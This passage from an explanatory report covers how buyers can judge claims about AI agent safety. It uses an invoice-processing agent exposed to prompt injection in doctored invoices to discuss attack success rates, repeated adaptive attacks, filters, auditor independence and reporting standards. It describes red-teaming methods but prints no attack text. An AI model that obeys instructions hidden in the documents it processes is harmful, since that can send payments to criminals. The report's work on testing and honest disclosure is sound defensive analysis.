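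AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This argument has some merit, because a rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond failed. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the insurance is on "Beazley paper", meaning that Beazley, an established insurer, issues the policies. That gives Beazley a strong reason to care whether the tests are any good, but AIUC's own share depends on its agreement with Beazley. A buyer could ask the vendor what the policy covers and up to what amount. If it excludes payments caused by prompt injection, the insurance is no evidence that the agent resists such attacks.

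AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a broader case for involving insurers. Its historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electricity, then a new danger. The company's safety mark now appears on billions of products. The essay also argues that a government able to police a market of private verifiers would have much less need for them. Insurers, however, need data on losses to set prices, and agents haven't been in use for long. An insurer can also cap its payouts, which leaves it little reason to worry about the largest losses.

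Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for keeping auditors independent:

- The auditor's payment must not depend on the result.
- The lead auditor must hold no direct stake in the company.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies must wait before working on the other side.
- No single client should provide too much of the auditor's income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of fees, but this may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

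The paper admits that these rules may not be enough if the company still chooses its auditor, and calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. AVERI itself relies on donations. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million, including money from AIUC and from employees of leading AI companies. Donations from employees are less of a problem than fees from their employers, but AIUC sells audits and certificates, and AVERI's proposals could increase demand for them.

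For a small purchase, the simplest solution is for the buyer to choose and pay the tester. Several buyers of the same invoice agent could split the cost if the vendor lets them share the results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some companies assess their own products against legal requirements before selling them, a procedure called conformity assessment. This applies to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that only processes invoices probably isn't high-risk, so if a vendor calls it "compliant with the AI Act", the finance director learns almost nothing about how it handles doctored invoices.

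Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity covers the same kind of outside attack as the EU's model contract clauses do. That would include prompt injection, although the article doesn't name it. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate (ASR). The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it isn't clear that these must include ASR.

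Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is meant to help by matching the law's terms to those of machine learning research. Until methods are agreed, two providers can both claim an "appropriate" level based on quite different tests.

For most high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. A CE mark on a recruitment agent usually means that the provider judged its own product to comply. Providers can be penalised for giving false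 information, so the declaration is more reliable than marketing material, but it isn't an independent audit. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit. The 2026 amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk AI | Original date | Date after the amendments |
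|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a buyer of a recruitment agent can't yet rely on the Act to make the provider test the agent. The buyer can ask for the same evidence by contract, and should tie any promise of compliance to the amended law rather than to a date that may change again.

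### A benchmark result inside a safety case

The finance director wants to know whether the company can use the agent without losing much money, and no test can establish that on its own. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors would verify most or all of a developer's safety case at AAL-2.

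Suppose the finance director's claim is that doctored invoices will cause no more than one wrongful payment in ten years. The argument might have four parts:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 hostile invoices arrive each year | Last year's fraud records | Criminals learn that an agent reads the mail |
| The agent obeys no more than 2% of them | Benchmark and independent tests | A higher ASR on new invoices |
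| A clerk catches 90% of the resulting payments | A trial with planted payments | The clerk approves payments in batches at month end |
| Somebody notices when any of this changes | Monitoring and notices from the vendor | The vendor changes the model without telling anyone |

With these figures, the expected number of wrongful payments is 24 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.048 a year, or about one every 21 years, so the claim holds. With the 10% ASR from the auditor's independent test, the expected number rises to 0.24 a year, or about one every four years, and the claim fails.

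The calculation also assumes that the clerk is equally likely to catch every wrongful payment. A forged invoice that fools the agent may be unusually convincing to people too, so the trial should use payments from successful attacks. Kasneci and Kasneci add that safety cases should report results over time and under realistic working conditions. A clerk who catches 90% of planted payments in the first week may catch far fewer after six months without seeing a wrongful payment.

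The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. If the vendor has promised to launch on Friday, its staff will look for evidence that the agent is safe, and many pages of test results can make a weak argument look thorough. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that this kind of confirmation bias is built into arguing that a system is safe.

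In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The work became a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on risk, so that they would make people think. Leveson would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Both remedies are good, but they depend on who does the work. A reviewer whose job is to refute the argument will achieve little if the vendor can ignore the findings or hire somebody more agreeable.

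Agreeing the limits before the test also makes it harder to rationalise a bad result. If the clerk catches 90% of wrongful payments, a limit of one missed payment in ten years corresponds to an ASR of about 4.2%. The finance director and the vendor could agree in writing to stop automatic payment if the ASR on the auditor's new invoices is higher than that. The auditor's result of 10% would then mean stopping automatic payment, however persuasive the rest of the document was.

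## Which reporting rules reduce overstated assurance?

The invoice vendor could fit most of what a finance director or an auditor needs on half a page, but no reporting standard currently requires it to. Researchers and public bodies have drawn up several lists of what a test report should contain. The lists differ in content and intended audience, and most are voluntary.

### What the existing standards ask for

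*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reports on whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) list its 28 criteria in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The criteria include the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty of the result, and whether anyone compared an automated judge with other graders. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Agent testers could use many of these criteria unchanged, but the current version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and leaves out red teaming.

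NIST's AI 800-2 covers both language models and agents, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and still seems to be a draft. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, and NIST's news list showed no final version in early December. NAAIMES designed its own guidance to complement the draft, but the NAAIMES guidance leaves out three things that the buyer of an invoice agent needs help with: red teaming, the special problems of agent tests, and the interpretation of results.

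The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of their most capable models. According to NAAIMES, the code requires their evaluations to show internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (somebody else can get it again). An invoice vendor doesn't have to write such a report, and its customers may never see the one on the underlying model.

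Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) designed *BenchmarkCards* to document a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations, but not the systems tested on it. The finance director could learn from a card that a benchmark has no doctored invoices, but not how the vendor's agent did on it.

Li and colleagues propose a minimum list for authors of agent safety benchmarks:

- the threat model and the agent's authority
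- how realistic the test environment is
- a measure that combines safety with usefulness
- the refusal rate on harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- the variation between runs, with 95% intervals
- a procedure for checking any model that acts as judge
- the correlation with general ability.

A vendor could use a benchmark that meets all eight requirements and still not say which version of its product it tested.

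The template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), is the closest to what a buyer needs. A report would describe the agent's model, tools, memory, safeguards and autonomy, then the attacker's capabilities, the scenarios, the pass marks, the results, and the plan for monitoring the agent and withdrawing a bad release. It would also list known issues and include some sample failures, each labelled with its cause. The template is part of a research survey, so nobody enforces it.

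The newest of these documents, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), proposes 55 security metrics and a way to combine them into one score. Han, Chen and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company China Mobile, submitted it to the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an internet draft, meaning a proposal still in progress, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

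| Standard | Written for | Who must follow it | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers of advanced models | Nobody | No, only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who run evaluations | Nobody | Yes |
| EU code, model report | Developers of the most capable models | Developers that sign the code | Mainly the model, not products built on it |
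| BenchmarkCards | Authors and users of benchmarks | Nobody | Not specifically |
| Minimum list by Li and colleagues | Authors of agent safety benchmarks | Nobody | Yes |
| Template by Qi and colleagues | Organisations that test and release agents | Nobody | Yes |
| Internet draft by Han and colleagues | Testers of agents | Nobody | Yes |

### A score of 98.2 and a floor

A reporting standard can itself produce a misleading number. Han and colleagues propose 55 metrics, each of which is a pass rate. The tester averages the metrics within each of four groups, then averages the groups to get a score out of 100. An agent that scores 80 or more counts as "low risk" and ready for large-scale use, provided it has no medium-risk or high-risk defects.

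Suppose an agent gets zero for resisting hidden instructions and 100 on the other 54 metrics. That metric is one of 14 in its group, so with equal weights it makes up 1/14 × 1/4 = 1.8% of the total, and the agent scores 98.2. In practice it would probably lose points on a few related metrics as well. The rule about defects should keep this agent out of the low-risk class if the tester counts the weakness as a serious defect. But a salesperson could still quote the 98.2, and a company that gave the agent its suppliers' invoices to read would be exposed to any instructions hidden in them.

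A tester may also adjust the weights to suit the type of agent and the business. This is sensible for one buyer's decision, but it means that two vendors' totals may not be comparable.

One of the draft's examples shows how a single score can hide differences between configurations. Han and colleagues tested an agent called OpenClaw with two different models. On a task with a faulty link to a paper, one model noticed the problem and stopped, while the other downloaded the wrong file and wrote a false summary. The agent received a single score of zero for avoiding invented information, which would not be useful to a buyer who planned to use the better model.

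Han and colleagues warn that people may treat a score as proof of absolute security, or apply one version's score to a whole product line. To prevent this, they say testers "should" publish the test's target, environment, boundaries and constraints along with the score. In internet standards, however, "should" is weaker than "must".

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, defines a set of attacks that any leading model should be able to withstand. The attacks use publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against, so a model that fails is vulnerable to known methods. Passing means only that a model meets this minimum, and FAR.AI does not claim that such a model is secure. Version 1.0 deliberately excludes adaptive attacks, which are more complex and take more resources to run.

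The Minimal Standard covers jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks, so an invoice vendor can't use it directly. But somebody could write a similar standard for invoice agents, with a published set of prompt injections that every product must resist. It would eliminate the worst products with little effort. Vendors might then advertise "meets the minimum standard" as if it meant "secure", so any such label should include a warning that stronger attacks may succeed.

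### Twelve things to report

The problems with "98% safe" suggest twelve items for a report on an agent's safety, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| What to report | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Applying the result to a version with other tools, permissions or settings |
| The attacker's knowledge, time and number of attempts | Assuming that an agent which resisted old attacks will resist a determined criminal |
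| The unit and the raw count | Reading 98% of runs as 98% of scenarios |
| A 95% interval | Treating 98% as exact |
| Attack success rate (ASR) after several numbers of attempts | Assuming that a criminal who fails once will give up |
| Results with safeguards on and off | Crediting the model with protection that comes from a filter the buyer may not have |
| The judge's accuracy | Assuming that every pass was really safe |
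| Ordinary tasks completed | Buying an agent that is safe because it does very little |
| Risks not tested | Taking the absence of a result for a good result |
| What got worse since the last version | Assuming that the newer version is safer in every way |
| Who tested, who paid and what else they ran | Taking a selected result for a typical one |
| An expiry date | Using an old result for an agent or a threat that has changed |

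If a brochure has room for only one line, it should give the configuration, the number of attacker attempts and the raw count. Readers can calculate a rough confidence interval from the count, but they need the configuration to know whether the filter was on.

The existing lists cover some of these items well. STREAM, Li and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all ask for uncertainty and for some check on an automated judge. Neither they nor Han and colleagues ask for the ASR after different numbers of attempts. This omission is understandable in STREAM, which covers tests of what a model can do when no attacker is involved, but it is a serious gap for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

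None of the four lists includes the tester's interests either. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, acknowledges that developers, outside testers, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests, which affect what they disclose. A report can address this in one sentence by stating who paid for the testing and whether the payment depended on the result.

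Many agent safety benchmarks don't report task success. Of the 40 benchmarks in the catalogue by Li and colleagues, 24 report only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one measures excessive refusals. A vendor that uses one of the 24 has to measure success on ordinary tasks itself, preferably in the same configuration as the safety test.

One reason to give test results an expiry date comes from older security research. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept testing intrusion detection on datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. Nobody can calculate exactly how long an agent's test result stays valid. Six months is a reasonable guess for a product whose model and attackers both change quickly, but the report should also name the changes that would make the result expire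 sooner.

### "98% safe", rewritten

The invoice vendor might report its results as follows, using invented figures. In this example, the vendor followed its own test of 500 runs with an outside test of 60 new doctored invoices. For each invoice, the tester had up to 20 attempts to make the agent propose a payment to the wrong account.

| Invoice agent 3.1 | Safety test report (invented figures) |
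|---|---|
| Main result | With the filter on, the tester succeeded at least once in 15 of 60 scenarios (25%; 95% interval 16% to 37%) |
| Configuration | One named model version, no fallback; reads email, checks orders and proposes payments, but can't make them |
| Attacker | Three specialists who knew about the filter, practised on a copy for a week and revised each attack after it failed |
| Filter on | Broken after 1 attempt: 3 of 60 (2% to 14%); after 5: 8 of 60 (7% to 24%); after 20: 15 of 60 |
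| Filter off | After 1 attempt: 12 of 60; after 5: 24 of 60; after 20: 36 of 60 |
| Vendor's own test | 490 of 500 runs safe: all 400 with ordinary invoices and 90 of 100 with doctored ones, using fixed attacks |
| Ordinary work | 372 of the 400 ordinary invoices processed correctly (93%) |
| Judge | A program checked proposed payments; people reread 200 of the 490 passes and found no mistakes |
| Worse than version 3.0 | Ten failures in the 100 doctored runs, up from six; chance could explain the rise |
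| Not tested | Fraud by employees, leaks of one supplier's prices to another, invoices in languages other than English |
| Who tested | An outside firm, for a fixed fee from the vendor; no other tests of this version |
| Expires | After six months, or when the model, prompt, tools, permissions or filter change |

The original 98% is still in the sixth row, but the reader can now see that every failure involved a doctored invoice. The main result comes first because it is the least favorable. It is also the most relevant to a company that criminals might target repeatedly. The intervals for the outside test are based on the number of scenarios, not the number of attempts.

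The report shows where a few of its lines leave room for doubt. If people reread 200 of the 490 passes and found no mistakes, up to five of the other 290 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A buyer who cares about German invoices can see that they should ask for another test, and a buyer who plans to turn off the filter can see that doing so raises the tester's success rate after 20 attempts from 25% to 60%.

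A salesperson could fairly say, "With its filter on, version 3.1 withstood the first attack in 57 of 60 test scenarios, but testers who had 20 attempts at each scenario got through in 15 of them."

Without the second half of that sentence, people would soon shorten it to "95% resistant to attack", which is no better than "98% safe". The salesperson should also mention that the tested agent could only propose payments, especially if the customer wants an agent that can make them.

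### Is there evidence that reporting rules work?

There is some evidence that developers leave out important details, but hardly any on whether reporting rules improve what buyers believe.

The best compliance study is by Reed and colleagues, who used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

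Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. But each report met far fewer for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23, and Google at most five of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question and saying what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong.

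Two of the omissions could have given readers too much assurance. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Readers of the original chart would have seen a modest improvement on the previous model without learning that Gemini could match experts.

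The other omission was a warning about how much the answer format affected scores on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer and reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1, which suggested that the newer model was no more capable. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI disclosed the format and the test's makers published their recommended method only after the o3 report.

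The study can't show whether STREAM improves reporting, because all three reports came out before it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and all three authors had helped write the standard they were applying. Their results give a good idea of what was missing in 2025, at least from reports on chemical and biological risks. No one seems to have compared agents' safety reports from before and after a reporting standard appeared.

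Gray Swan's shared benchmark has made developers' results for agents easier to compare without any such standard. A shared test may improve comparability more than a checklist does, though it doesn't require anyone to report what the test leaves out.

There is even less evidence about how reporting affects readers. Sokol and colleagues ran user studies with people who create and use benchmarks, and found that BenchmarkCards can make it easier to choose a suitable benchmark. Judging how safe an agent is is a different task. There seems to be no published experiment on whether reporting intervals, raw counts or results for repeated attempts leads buyers to more accurate conclusions about agents.

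Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show some purchasing managers the claim "98% safe" and others the half-page report, then ask both groups in what share of scenarios an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed in the outside test. The correct answer is 25%. The longer report might help only people who already understand statistics, or it might reassure everyone else simply by looking thorough. Until somebody runs the experiment, there is reason to expect that the twelve items prevent mistakes, but no proof that they do.

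### Can a report be useful without helping attackers?

Detailed results can help criminals as well as buyers, because an attack that works on one agent may work on another. If a report describes such an attack, the company can't withdraw that information after publication.

MLCommons, the industry group behind the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, publishes some results and keeps the rest for controlled review. It treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. It publishes each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. One member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons carried out the attacks.

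MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular types of harm because it decided that such sensitive figures need margins of error, which the current benchmark can't provide. The benchmark has only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm, and its judge makes too many mistakes. The invoice vendor could apply the same rule to its own figures for leaks, overpayments and payments to strangers, reporting only raw counts until it has enough tests to give a useful rate.

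Withholding results can deprive organisations of useful information. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that deal with it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all the models.

How much a buyer can trust a controlled review depends on who controls it. MLCommons decides which reviewers to authorise, and several of the benchmark's authors work for companies that build AI, such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. This doesn't mean that the review is biased, but a buyer would have more reason to trust it if MLCommons named the reviewers, said what they saw and published any objections.

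None of the twelve items requires a vendor to publish an attack. The invoice vendor can report, without revealing any of the invoices, that its tester had 20 attempts and knew about the filter. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest publishing overall figures and cleaned-up records of failures, while withholding the text of attacks and sensitive tool settings. The finance director's auditor could read the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

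The test itself can also be too harmless. Han and colleagues allow only artificial attack samples that contain nothing a criminal could use directly. This reduces the risk of an accident, but an agent might pass because the attacks weren't realistic. Isolating the test from real systems, which they also require, is better protection because it allows stronger attacks.

### Won't developers train on the test?

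A standard that encourages all developers to report the same benchmark also gives them a reason to train for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that developers can tune a model to a benchmark's format as well as its questions, and suspect that tuning to the format could raise a model's score even if it has never seen any of the test questions.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It begins with models that handle text and images, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help the buyer of an invoice agent yet. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a similar approach in chemistry. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.) Scale AI kept the benchmark's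 600 questions away from the models because, one of its executives said, models overfit to tests that circulate widely. This argument is sound, although Scale has an interest in making it because it builds such tests.

Secret tests are harder to check for faults because outsiders could not tell, for example, that a hidden instruction never loaded. As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example and keeping the rest private. The finance director could judge from one doctored invoice whether the test resembles the company's mail, and a developer would gain very little by training on it.

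Regularly replacing test tasks also helps. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping habits change. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed for comparison over time and adding new ones based on recent attacks. In its next test, the invoice vendor could reuse 20 of its 60 scenarios and replace the other 40, which would also help show whether the old results were inflated.

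### What would it cost a small vendor?

A large developer can pay for specialists and thousands of test runs, while a company with ten employees may not be able to. Strict reporting rules could therefore favour large companies, even if their agents are no safer.

Seven of the twelve items need no new tests. The vendor should already know its configuration, which attacks it used, how it counted the results, who paid and what it left out. It can calculate an interval in a few minutes and choose an expiry date. The other five items are repeated attempts, tests without the filter, a check on the judge, a record of ordinary work and a comparison with the previous version. These need extra runs, earlier results or somebody's time.

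Computing costs need not prevent outside testing. The hypothetical outside test has at most 60 × 20 × 2 = 2,400 runs. At 40,000 tokens a run, it would use up to 96 million tokens, which would cost $480 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The three specialists' wages would cost far more.

NAAIMES notes that outside testers often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. One way to keep the burden reasonable is to ask for more evidence as the agent gets more power. A small test may be enough for an agent that can only draft entries for a clerk to check, but a vendor that wants its agent to transfer €200,000 without approval should expect to pay for serious adversarial testing first.

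A small vendor that can't afford a test can write "not tested" in that test's row. This costs nothing and is more informative than a blank, but it makes the vendor look worse than a rival who doesn't mention the subject. A buyer who wants honest answers should therefore require every bidder to fill in the same form.

### Filling in the form without being candid

A vendor can complete all twelve rows and still mislead people. It could hire a weak attacker, check the judge on ten easy runs, or list 30 trivial untested risks to hide the serious one. Simula complained that Anthropic had reported regressions beneath a reassuring headline. A form that records only whether the vendor reported its regressions wouldn't have revealed that problem.

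Reporting rules are harder to satisfy with empty answers when they require numbers instead of a yes or no. For example, a vendor could have to report how many of the judge's verdicts people checked and how many were wrong, which shows how thorough the check was. The reporting form can also require the attacker's best result on the first line, so the vendor can't choose a more flattering headline.

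Neither rule stops a vendor from inventing figures or leaving out a bad test. To guard against that, the buyer still needs both a contract that includes the report and an auditor who can see the vendor's records.

Another useful STREAM requirement is that a report should state what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether the developer wrote this down before the test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied did so. Before the outside test begins, the invoice vendor could give the finance director a dated letter promising not to offer automatic payment if the tester gets through in more than six of the 60 scenarios. If the tester then got through in 15, the vendor would have to keep that promise or explain in writing why it had changed its mind.
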